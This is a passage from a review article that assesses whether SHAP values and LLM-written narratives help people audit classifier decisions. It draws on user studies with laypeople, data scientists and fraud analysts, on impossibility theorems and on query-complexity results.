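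In the first survey, people compared GPT-4's explanation with their own two-line explanation of why a classifier had mislabeled a photograph, for example by mistaking a lighthouse for a missile. For some explanations, the researchers gave GPT-4 the part of the picture that mattered, which they had identified by blurring it and seeing the classification change. In the lighthouse picture, it was a cloud. Respondents rated these grounded explanations at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% for explanations written without that information.

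Both numbers overstate the preference for GPT-4's explanations. Respondents could say that their own explanation was better, that the two were similar, or that GPT-4's was better, and the last two answers both counted in GPT-4's favour. Random answers would therefore favour GPT-4 67% of the time, so the ungrounded texts did no better than chance and the grounded ones beat it by about nine points. Martens and colleagues tested against 50% instead, so the result for the lighthouse came out as significant even though exactly a third of respondents gave each answer. The abstract of the published version gives a slightly higher figure for the grounded texts, over 78%, which makes little difference to the comparison with chance.

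The answers from data scientists in the third survey are more informative, because these participants saw the SHAP values and a plot. They still mostly found the narratives convincing, and 81.4% of the time they agreed that the narrative was a valuable addition to the plot. But their answers depended heavily on who they thought the text was for.

| Agreed that the narratives... | Laypeople | Data scientists, for their own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
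|---|---|---|---|
| are easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| give more confidence in one's understanding | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| make understanding faster | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| are something they would like to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

These data scientists came from the researchers' professional network, so they were probably not a hostile audience. Even so, fewer than half felt more confident or faster with the text. They were enthusiastic about giving it to other people, but the third column shows only their guesses about what those people would find useful.

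Their comments help explain the gap. Six saw little added value because the plot and table already contained the same information. Five complained that GPT-4 went beyond the facts. One argued in favor of the text because it is easier to check a story against the numbers than to build one from them. That would help only auditors who also have the numbers.

An error in the paper's sample narrative shows why the checking matters. GPT-4 wrote that a refused loan applicant lives in "their own house", but he is listed in the data as renting his home. A reader who had only the narrative would have no reason to doubt the sentence. Martens and colleagues used GPT-4's first answer rather than the best of several, so this is probably a fair sample of what the method produced at the time.

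Some of the laypeople also criticised the narratives for covering too few features, which they thought gave an incomplete picture of the prediction. Martens and colleagues reply that they aimed to cover only the most important features, which suits a customer better than an auditor.

### Comprehension with a narrative or a plot

The fourth survey is the only one of the four that showed laypeople both formats, and the only one whose questions had correct answers. Participants answered four kinds of question about credit decisions, once with a SHAP narrative and once with a SHAP plot.

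| Question | Narrative | Plot | One-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes the reasons? | 83.8% | 33.8% | below 0.001 |
| How would the decision probably change if two features changed? | 64.7% | 48.5% | 0.029 |
| Which statement matches the narrative or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% | 0.237 |
| What would you decide? (share agreeing with the classifier) | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.500 |

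The first row shows a large gap of 50 points, but the task favored the narratives. Martens and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary, so participants with a narrative could look for the option closest to its last lines, while those with a plot had to compose a summary first. A ready-made summary is useful to anyone who needs one, but the gap is weaker evidence that the text helped people understand the classifier better. The third question also asked for a match, though not specifically to a summary, and the gap there was only six points.

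The second question is a better test of understanding, because participants had to work out something that wasn't in front of them. Narratives were ahead by 16 points. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two formats were equal, and the test was one-sided, so it could only detect an advantage for narratives. A test that allowed for either format being better would give about 0.057, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each of the eight questions was also about a different loan applicant, so some of the gap may come from some applicants' cases being easier than others.

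Participants also compared the two formats directly, on four statements about their own experience. Between 72% and 85% preferred the narratives on each statement, including 72.1% on speed. In fact, they took about a minute per question with either format, and on average 10.6% longer with the narratives. The difference wasn't significant, but there is no sign of the time saving that most of them reported.

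People who took longer over a narrative answered more accurately, while the relationship for plots wasn't significant. Martens and colleagues argue from this that the extra time was well spent. But the two estimates are almost identical (0.00059 per second for narratives and 0.00061 for plots), so they don't show that time spent on a narrative helps more than time spent on a plot. Careful people may be slower and more accurate whatever they are reading.

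The last row is closest to an auditor's work. People understood more with narratives but agreed with the classifier equally often, in 30 of 68 cases with each format. So there is no sign that the narratives increased reliance, though this measure doesn't distinguish spotting a wrong refusal from rejecting a correct one. Participants also read in the question that their bank accepted only applicants with high creditworthiness, which gave them a reason to refuse people whatever the classifier had predicted.

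### Adding text to a plot

An employer could give auditors both formats, with the text underneath the plot. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, with 128 people recruited online. They fixed their main analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose whichever result looked best.

Each participant went through seven scenarios twice, once with only a plot and once with the plot and a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the participants had the text in the first round and half in the second. Five scenarios used tabular data, and two of those used SHAP. One SHAP plot explained a single patient's risk of dying, and the other, a beeswarm plot, summarised SHAP values for many cases in a manufacturing dataset.

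After each scenario, participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.61 with the plot alone and 3.96 with the text, a gain of 0.35. Ratings rose in all seven scenarios, including by 0.41 for the beeswarm plot, which participants had found hardest to understand without the text, and by 0.19 for highlighted words in a job applicant's biography, which they had found easiest.

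This is good evidence that the text makes people feel they understand more. The study had no questions with correct answers, so it doesn't show that they do understand more. It also doesn't isolate the effect of putting the same information into words. With the plot alone, participants got a description of the scenario, the origin of the data and the type of plot. The text added instructions for reading the plot, an interpretation of the case and an analogy, and the model was prompted to close with a remark on how the explanation helps users. In a scenario about faulty circuit boards, the remark was that such images had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93% in an earlier study. A sentence like that might well raise people's ratings without explaining anything about the board.

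Excluding the 53 of 128 participants who failed at least one check of attention or honesty raised the gain slightly, to 0.38. An earlier round with 63 people and texts by the much older GPT-4o had found a gain of 0.43. The two rounds used different participants, so the drop probably isn't meaningful, but there is no sign that a better language model makes people feel they understand much more. The benefit may come largely from having any competent guide to reading the plot.

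*ContextualSHAP* tried to separate the effect of a generic guide from that of one written for the reader. Its software package sends ChatGPT the SHAP values and plots, descriptions of the features, background on the task, and the reader's language and level of expertise. The researchers tried it on a classifier that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. These are the ratings, averaged over several statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

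| | SHAP plot alone | Plot with generic text | Plot with contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

Seven people are too few to establish a pattern, so the table can only suggest one. For the laypeople, adding any text made a bigger difference (1.09 points) than tailoring it (0.64). Some of them especially valued having the explanation in their native language, which a language model can easily provide and a bar chart cannot. Even the tailored text scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The doctors already understood the blood tests and wanted something short and focused.

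The "context" in these texts can also include information the classifier never used. In a sample text from the package, one patient had a high level of the liver enzyme GGT, with a SHAP value of +0.20. ChatGPT wrote that this could indicate liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". That is sensible general medicine, but alcohol use, like the clinical notes in NEURON's narratives, played no part in the prediction, because the table had no column for it. An auditor could waste time looking for a drinking history.

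### Legal experts and fraud analysts

*The explanation dialogues* studied data protection experts who, unlike most participants so far, had a professional reason to check a decision. It asked them to act as a bank's internal legal consultant. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. They looked at explanations of a credit classifier, including a SHAP plot of its overall behaviour and, for eight of them, SHAP plots for individual applicants.

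The experts didn't much like either the overall plot or the individual plots. They found the overall plot unclear and of little use for contesting a decision. They were divided on the individual plots, but tended to think these gave too little information about the reasons for a decision, and agreed more strongly that they were inadequate for verifying whether a decision was lawful and fair. Some of the experts wanted written text, but this is only limited support for language models, because the study showed no text written by one and the experts had to imagine it. Another method they saw, LORE, explains a decision as a rule in words and conditions. The four people who saw it disagreed widely about whether it helped, and they wanted that explanation in natural language too.

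DiCE is a method that lists changes that would have led to a different decision. One expert thought its result seemed "great to make a customer happy", because it told the customer how to improve their creditworthiness, but couldn't see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. SHAP narratives could easily have the same strength and weakness, so we should be wary of judging them by how satisfied people are with them.

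Fraud analysts have used SHAP narratives in their daily work. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OCBC, a bank in Singapore, looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. A classifier scores each customer using 280 features. A language model then gets the ten features with the largest SHAP values and writes a short list of warning signs for the analyst who reviews the case.

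In an early version, analysts saw the score with a SHAP plot. They said the plot was slow to read and required them to know what each feature meant. One feature, for example, was called "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", which the narratives describe as a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's usual level. Analysts said the narratives made reviews easier, let them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible, and drew their attention to warning signs they might not normally monitor.

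This is testimony from a team of three analysts after one month, reported by the bank staff who built the system. The staff didn't measure how long reviews took or how many mistakes analysts made with each format. The comments are still useful, because the analysts had used both formats on real cases and had a practical reason to care which was better. But some of the benefit may come from the readable feature names, which the bank could have put on the plot.

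The paper also reports that the share of alerts which analysts confirmed as money mules rose from 61% to 89%. The 61% comes from an older system of fixed rules, so the comparison is mainly between two ways of choosing whom to investigate, and the rise should not be credited to the narratives. Also, an alert counts as a success when an analyst confirms it, and the analysts had read the narrative first. If a persuasive narrative made them readier to confirm, the figure would rise even if the system had found no more criminals.

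The bank's evaluation gives some reason to worry that the texts could persuade people of wrong explanations. On 20 confirmed cases, independent evaluators gave the chosen language model's texts 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. The three language models the bank tried sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally tenfold. One of the paper's sample narratives says that "the entity has been around" for over 32 years and suggests that someone might be using established accounts for crime. The 32 years may well be the customer's age, since the classifier's most important feature is the number of days since the customer's birth. The analyst confirmed the alert, and the customer may have been a money mule, but if the 32 years is an age, the text's reasoning was wrong.

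### Is it the words or what they say?

People may prefer a text to a SHAP plot because they like reading words or because they like what that text tells them. Separating the two requires an experiment that varies one at a time. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) came close to such an experiment in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, using QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from 15 features.

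The study compared SHAP with a simpler method called occlusion. A feature's occlusion value is how much the output falls when that feature is changed to a baseline and the others stay the same. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old. One invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, the predicted risk would have been 30.8 percentage points lower.

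Unlike SHAP values, occlusion values don't add up to the prediction. The six shown for this patient total 108 points, because the features strengthen each other's effects and each value includes all of the shared effect. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the loan example from the first section. Removing the postcode lowers the risk from 0.62 to 0.46, and removing the missed payments lowers it to 0.40, so the occlusion values are 0.16 and 0.22. They total 0.38, although the risk is only 0.32 above the average. However, an auditor might want to know what the classifier would have predicted without a particular feature, and can work this out from its occlusion value.

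Participants saw SHAP values as a chart, and occlusion values as either a chart or a list of sentences. The sentences came from a fixed template, not a language model. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation.

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public (94 people) | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students (69 people) | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

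For the general public, the difference in ratings seems to have come entirely from the format. Switching from a SHAP chart to an occlusion chart didn't change the average rating, but putting the same occlusion values into sentences raised it by about a point. The medical students rated the occlusion text and the occlusion chart almost the same. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor, which holds better for laypeople than for people with some training. The results for trust were less consistent. Compared with the SHAP chart, the public trusted the occlusion text significantly more, while the students trusted the occlusion chart significantly more.

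The study also tested whether people knew what the numbers meant. After each explanation, they chose between four descriptions of a feature's percentage, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Only the medical students looking at occlusion values did reliably better than that, at roughly 39%, and neither group did significantly better with occlusion than with SHAP. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature at least three times out of four. People could identify the largest number without understanding what it measured, and their confidence in their own understanding didn't reflect this.

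The experiment had no text version of SHAP, so it can't show how much of the text's advantage over a SHAP chart would remain if the text reported SHAP values. Rago and colleagues left one out because they thought that no short sentence could describe a SHAP value both accurately and understandably, and that a simplified sentence would misrepresent the method.

SHAP narratives avoid this problem by using sentences that fit occlusion better. In the first section's example, the postcode was said to account for 13 percentage points of the applicant's risk. Most readers would probably think the risk would be 49% without the postcode, when it would be 46%. That error is small, but it would be large for the cancer patient. The SHAP values divide less than 32 points among all the features, while removing the difficulty swallowing alone takes away almost 31. A reader of a fluent SHAP narrative could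 therefore feel well informed while badly underestimating that symptom's effect.

*Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (Ziems, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two written explanations, which kept the format roughly constant. The classifier was a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a piece of network traffic that ends in a verdict of "benign" or "threat". One explanation came from a template with a sentence for each question on the path to the verdict. GPT-4 wrote the other after being told to explain the result in simple terms.

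Ten evaluators, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, took a quiz about ten predictions. They answered true, false or unsure to whether the verdict would have stayed the same if a feature had had a specific different value. They averaged 17.3 out of 25 with GPT-4's texts and 12.4 with the template. They also rated GPT-4's texts as high in quality 52% of the time, compared with 30% for the template's.

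This result shows that two texts about the same prediction can differ a great deal in what people learn from them, but not whether text beats SHAP values, because nobody saw any SHAP values. The template was also a weak baseline. Guessing true or false at random would score 12.5 on average, so people seem to have learned nothing useful for the quiz from the template. GPT-4 also had more information, because its prompt contained the whole tree, while the template described only the path taken. Knowing where the other branches lead helps people say what would happen at a different value. With ten evaluators whose scores varied widely, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

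### What a preference can reveal

The most consistent finding in these studies is that text is easier for people who aren't used to reading plots. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, people who rarely used explanation tools gained more from the text than people who often did. Data scientists and doctors were also less impressed than laypeople. A preference for text therefore depends on what the reader already knows how to read, and a professional auditor who works with SHAP plots every day may respond more like the data scientists than the laypeople.

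A preference for narratives can also accurately reflect that they take less effort to use. The fraud analysts probably did find them less tiring, which matters in a job with a hundred cases a week, because an auditor with energy to spare could use it to look at the original documents. But people are unreliable judges of even this kind of benefit. The participants who felt they worked faster with narratives did not.

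People can't easily judge whether an explanation would help them catch a fault, because they don't know which faults they have missed. Rago and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care doctors in which self-reported understanding of an explanation did not correlate with its effect on what the doctors did.

A text that people like could also make an audit worse by encouraging over-reliance. Truss and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the model's prediction, and adding the text raised the average rating from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all of this increase was among people who also felt they understood more. If they had truly understood more, their trust should have risen for sound predictions and fallen for unsound ones, but the study didn't test that. Even a text that explained nothing might have raised trust. Truss and colleagues accept that a logical-sounding text may have created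 an illusion of understanding, and for high-stakes uses they recommend testing whether people can find errors.

None of the studies in this section asked people to find an error they didn't already know about. The legal experts' questionnaire came closest, since it included one applicant whom the classifier had rightly refused and another it had wrongly refused. The experts judged the explanations similarly for both.

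## Do SHAP values themselves help auditors find faults?

In five experiments between 2019 and 2026, people who saw SHAP values did not judge individual cases reliably better than people who saw only the classifier's score. A written explanation that only matches SHAP would therefore be little help in finding wrong decisions, so researchers also need to compare it with the score alone. The best result for SHAP comes from a different task, in which people saw the values for a thousand rows at once and had to spot a fault in a whole column.

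### What an auditor could do with a SHAP value

SHAP values look most promising for finding unjustified reasons. In the loan example, if the bank's policy is to ignore an applicant's address, an auditor who sees the postcode's SHAP value of 0.13 can object without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. The auditor couldn't find this problem from the predicted risk of 0.62 alone.

It is less obvious how SHAP values would help with wrong decisions. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* suggests two ways. A large value may seem counter-intuitive to someone who knows the field, giving them reason to doubt the prediction. Or it may draw their attention to a fact in the row that they had overlooked. With dozens of features, the values could also save time by showing where to look first.

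The same paper tested these ideas on students. In the first experiment, a classifier had used five features from census data to label people as earning more than $50,000 a year, and 102 undergraduates on a machine learning course judged whether each label was correct. Each student judged ten cases with the row and the classifier's score, then judged the same ten again with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them, though the gain may have come from seeing the cases a second time. A further test ruled out a difference of five points or more, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

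The second experiment used 13 features about school pupils and 57 participants, mostly graduate students. It also found no significant gain, but the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP values could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them.

SHAP values did change what people thought about. In one case, the pupil's number of absences had a large SHAP value. Eleven of the 29 participants who saw that value mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with two of the 20 who didn't. The researchers had hoped for this effect on attention, but it may not help much with finding errors. The classifier had already taken the absences into account, so noticing them gives a reader no new reason to disagree with it.

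### Fraud analysts at work

Students might not know enough about incomes or school grades to disagree with a classifier. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran a similar test with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real card payments to an online shop. The shop's classifier automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and the analysts decide on those in between. They first saw only the details of each payment, then the classifier's score as well, and finally an explanation too. Each explanation described the six most important of 111 features in plain language, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green.

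The analysts did best without the classifier's help. With only the payment details, they made the correct decision 62.0% of the time. Adding the classifier's score reduced this to 51.0%, about what guessing would achieve, because the researchers had chosen a sample in which half of the payments were fraudulent. Adding SHAP values raised it to 59.7%, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't significant, even at the study's lenient 10% level.

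That sample was a poor match for the analysts' normal work, where about 15% of the payments they review are fraudulent. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), with the same three analysts, the real fraud rate and 500 payments in each condition. They also let analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They added two placebo explanations, one listing features picked at random and the other listing obviously irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

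| What the analysts saw | Correct, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Correct, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| Details, score and SHAP values | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s |
| Details, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
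| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

This time the score improved accuracy, and adding SHAP values made no difference except to slow the analysts down by 16 seconds per payment. The placebos did about as well as SHAP. In the first study, the score had lowered accuracy and SHAP only partly reversed the drop. Since the two studies conflict on whether the score helps, that apparent benefit is weak evidence for SHAP.

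Accuracy is also a bad measure at this fraud rate. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table, but would catch no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore preferred to measure the share of possible revenue the shop lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as costing three times the value of the payment and a wrongly blocked sale as costing 0.8 times its value. By this measure the shop lost 8.9% with the score alone, 9.7% with SHAP values and 9.0% with random features, and none of the explanations differed significantly from the score alone.

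The share of frauds caught fell from 49% to 38%, but the difference wasn't significant, and each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The extra time is more certain, though the order of the conditions may explain some of it. SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos were the last, by which point they may have learned to ignore explanations.

The analysts could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this did not improve their decisions. They rated the available information as high quality for 64% of payments with SHAP values, compared with 54% with the score alone, and rated the placebos much lower. In interviews, one analyst described giving up on explanations that didn't make sense, while another checked each one carefully. They wanted explanations that were easy to verify against the rest of the data, and some indication of how accurate similar ones had been.

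Neither study quite tests an audit. The classifier had left these payments undecided, so the analysts had no classifier decision to overturn. Auditors would also want to examine the payments it had confidently approved or rejected, where a bad reason might be easier to see. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that explanations may be less useful for uncertain cases than for others.

### Eight versions of SHAP

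Perhaps the analysts had the wrong kind of SHAP values. The Shapley formula uses the model's expected output when some features are unknown, which depends on the values used to replace them. In the loan example, software could replace an unknown postcode with that of any other applicant, or only with that of another applicant who had also missed three payments. The two choices can give different SHAP values for the same prediction.

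Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight such choices. Their 37 participants included only five professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning well. Together, the participants completed 3,735 case reviews, using a company's card-payment data and four public datasets on maternal health, income and credit. For each case they saw the classifier's score, the row and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values with short template sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They didn't know which version they were seeing. They judged whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

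The table gives the results as odds ratios. For correct decisions and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation, and for clarity it means an average explanation.

| What stands in for an unknown feature | Correct decisions | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in a set range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
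| Values from other rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from other rows, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar rows | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight had a significant effect on correct decisions. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, the estimates imply they would be right 64% to 74% of the time with one. The margins of error are wide, so a version of SHAP could have helped by a few points without showing a significant effect. Explanations didn't save time either, as the median review took 0% to 16% longer with one.

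Confidence rose, most clearly for the versions based on averages, similar rows and values that would change the prediction. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine without enough scrutiny. The worry is reasonable, but the paper reports how confident people felt and doesn't report whether explanations made them follow wrong predictions more often.

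Some of this confidence was also misplaced because the explanations themselves were often inaccurate. To produce them quickly, the researchers estimated SHAP values with a neural network, and they checked the estimates against a slower, more precise calculation. The two methods agreed on the most important feature only 63% of the time for the version based on similar rows, and 53% of the time for the version based on values that would change the prediction. These two versions raised confidence the most.

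The classifier's error had the largest influence on people's accuracy. The further its score was from the truth, the less likely people were to decide correctly, with an odds ratio of 0.19. Some of these cases would probably have misled anyone, but we would also expect this drop in accuracy if people mostly followed the score. Auditors need to do well on these cases. The paper gives one accuracy figure for each version of SHAP across all cases, so a version that helped people when the classifier was wrong and harmed their accuracy when it was right would seem to have no effect.

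### Metrics that don't predict what people think

Researchers often choose between explanation methods without involving people. One common metric removes features in the explanation's order of importance and measures how quickly the classifier becomes uncertain, since a faithful explanation should rank the features that matter first. Another, sparsity, measures whether an explanation concentrates on a few features, which is supposed to make it easier to read.

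Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that no standard metric was associated with higher clarity or confidence. The version that used zero as the stand-in value did best on the removal test but had the worst clarity rating. The version based on rows with outputs in a chosen range gave the sparsest explanations, but people found it confusing too. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

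The paper concludes that these metrics can't substitute for studies of people's behaviour. But it tested whether they predict clarity and confidence, which are opinions. It provides little evidence on whether they predict better decisions, because no version of SHAP improved decisions. The metrics may still be useful for their original purpose of checking an explanation against the classifier.

### Why SHAP can fail an auditor

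Obscure feature names can't explain these results, since the fraud analysts had plain-language descriptions of the features and still did no better with SHAP values than with the score alone. Such names, like those in the money-mule classifier from the previous section, can still make a SHAP plot useless to its reader.

A fault can also be spread across many small SHAP values. Suppose the bank replaces the postcode with ten columns about the applicant's neighbourhood, and each gets a SHAP value of 0.013. Together they still push the applicant over the threshold, but in a table with 111 features, all ten might be missing from a list of the top six. The auditor would see the missed payments at the top and find nothing to object to.

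Correlated features can also make SHAP rankings change when a model is retrained. The first section showed how a redundant column can take over part of another column's SHAP value. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives an example in which the columns stay the same. If a lender trains the same kind of classifier 20 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the ratio of debt to income first the other half. The paper proves that with such features no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. SHAP may still describe each of the 20 classifiers correctly, so this matters less to someone auditing one decision. It matters a lot to someone who wants to say what the lender's method generally relies on, or whose bank retrains its classifier every month.

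A SHAP value of zero doesn't rule out a fault either. For example, a classifier might add the contribution of postcode to those of the other features, with no interactions. If there are three equally common postcodes, which contribute 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 to the predicted risk, the average contribution is 0.30. An applicant from the second postcode therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for postcode, even though moving to either of the others would change their predicted risk by 10 percentage points.

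Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is very general. Take any rule that looks at a feature's SHAP value and announces whether small changes to that feature would affect the output. Let *sensitivity* be the share of correct answers the rule can guarantee when the changes do matter, and *specificity* the share it can guarantee when they don't. For classifiers flexible enough to include most neural networks,

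$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

A coin toss gets one half on each, so no rule based on SHAP values can guarantee anything better. The proof works because SHAP values depend, through the baseline, on how the classifier behaves far from the applicant's case. However the classifier behaves near that case, one can produce any SHAP value by altering its outputs for distant cases.

This is a worst-case result, and SHAP might work better on classifiers trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on several standard datasets and varied one feature at a time. SHAP was close to random guessing both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. On tabular data, simpler methods that use only the classifier's behaviour near the case sometimes did better.

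Even without any of these defects, SHAP values would not show whether a prediction is right, which is probably the main reason the experiments were disappointing. A fraud analyst who learns that a new delivery address raised the score still has to work out whether the customer has moved house.

### A fault that shows up across a thousand rows

People have done better with SHAP when looking for faulty data. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners in census data with the average age, 38. This imitates a common way of filling in missing entries. They trained classifiers on data with and without the fault, then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which classifiers had learned from faulty data.

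People shown scatter plots of SHAP values for 1,000 rows were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 40.7% for people shown only the predictions. The difference was significant, although each group had only 20 people. Because 40.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing, the 17 points above chance are a fairer measure of the benefit than the 27-point gap. The fault presumably appeared in the plots as a cluster of unusual values at age 38.

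Chen and colleagues also trained a program to do the same task, to see how much information the explanations contained. The program was right 63% of the time with SHAP values from one row, 84% with ten rows and almost always with a hundred. So an auditor working through loan files one at a time could easily miss a fault that a plot of the whole table would show, though people given the full plots still missed much of the information in them.

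They also knew what to look for because they had practised on 15 examples of the same fault with feedback, which real auditors don't get to do. In an earlier study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, which the paper describes, 11 data scientists explored a classifier with SHAP or another explanation tool and suggested what might be wrong. Four mentioned the missing values and three mentioned some redundant features. The study had no group without the tools, so we don't know how many would have noticed these problems anyway.

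SHAP's success was specific to that task. When Chen and colleagues instead asked people whether raising a feature would raise the output, those with SHAP values were right 41.4% of the time, compared with 48.6% for those with no explanation and 69.4% for those with LIME, which works from similar cases. This matches the theory, since SHAP values weren't designed to answer that question.

### How many queries does an audit need?

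An auditor who can run the classifier can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from SHAP values. To find out whether postcode matters, the auditor can submit two applications that differ only in postcode and compare the decisions. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many fewer applications an auditor would need if each decision came with an explanation.

They call a feature sensitive if at least one such pair gets different decisions. Let ε be the smallest share of pairs with different decisions that the auditor wants to detect, and δ the acceptable chance of missing it. Without explanations, the auditor can test pairs at random. The chance that *n* pairs all get matching decisions is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the number needed grows in proportion to (1/ε) log(1/δ). The auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting a postcode effect that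 occurs in 1% of pairs.

The paper covers three kinds of explanation, and SHAP is not among them.

- A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would have got the other decision. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, one query is enough. The shortest way to the threshold changes every feature in proportion to its weight, so if the counterfactual leaves a feature alone, its weight is zero.
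- An anchor gives a range of values around the case within which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, anchors don't help at all with a linear classifier, because the range can lie entirely on the side away from the threshold. With more typical anchors, on census data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to learn the classifier equally well.
- A decision path lists the questions that a decision tree asked about the case. The worst case grows with the number of questions and outcomes in the tree, but the average was much lower. For a tree with 1,030 of them, trained on credit card defaults, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, while random testing needed 905.

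These results depend on strong assumptions. The auditor knows what type of classifier the bank uses and gets truthful answers for any combination of values it submits, even ones no real applicant would have. The auditor is also an algorithm, so the results don't account for people misreading explanations or getting tired.

SHAP would do well in the easiest of these settings. For a linear score with weight *w*ᵢ on feature *i*, the usual SHAP value is

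$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where *x̄*ᵢ is the feature's average. One nonzero value therefore proves that the weight isn't zero. Something similar holds for more complicated classifiers when the stand-ins come from other rows at random. A feature that the classifier never uses then has an exact SHAP value of zero, so the 0.13 for postcode proves that the classifier uses postcode for at least some applicants. When the stand-ins come from similar rows, even this isn't safe, because an unused feature can get credit for its correlation with one that the classifier does use.

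Clearing a feature is harder, as the three postcodes showed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing it by running the classifier many times with different values. Direct testing is also better when the auditor doesn't trust the bank. Yadav and colleagues consider a bank that gives its true decisions but false explanations. The auditor could check anchors by sampling cases inside them, but that can take more queries than ignoring the explanations and testing random pairs.

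## Does the text help people catch wrong decisions?

Based on the evidence so far, written explanations probably do not help people catch wrong decisions. In experiments with tabular data, they have mostly made people follow a classifier more often without making them better at telling when it is wrong. Following the classifier more often can raise people's accuracy even when they catch fewer of its errors, so a study that reports only accuracy can make worse auditing look like an improvement.

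### Higher accuracy, fewer errors caught

Suppose a bank's classifier approves or refuses 100 loan applications and gets 70 of the decisions right. An auditor reviews all 100 and follows the classifier 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The bank then adds a written explanation to every case, and the auditor starts following the classifier 90% of the time.

| | Follows 80% | Follows 90% |
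|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 56 | 63 |
| Right decisions overruled (false alarms) | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong decisions overruled (errors caught) | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 24 | 27 |
| Correct final decisions | 62 | 66 |

The auditor's accuracy has risen by four points, but they catch half as many errors. To see why, let *p* be the share of decisions the classifier gets right, *a* the share of right decisions the auditor follows, and *b* the share of wrong ones. Then

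$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Raising *a* by 0.10 adds 0.07 to the accuracy, and raising *b* by 0.10 subtracts 0.03. With any classifier that is right more than half of the time, raising *a* adds more to the accuracy than an equal rise in *b* subtracts.

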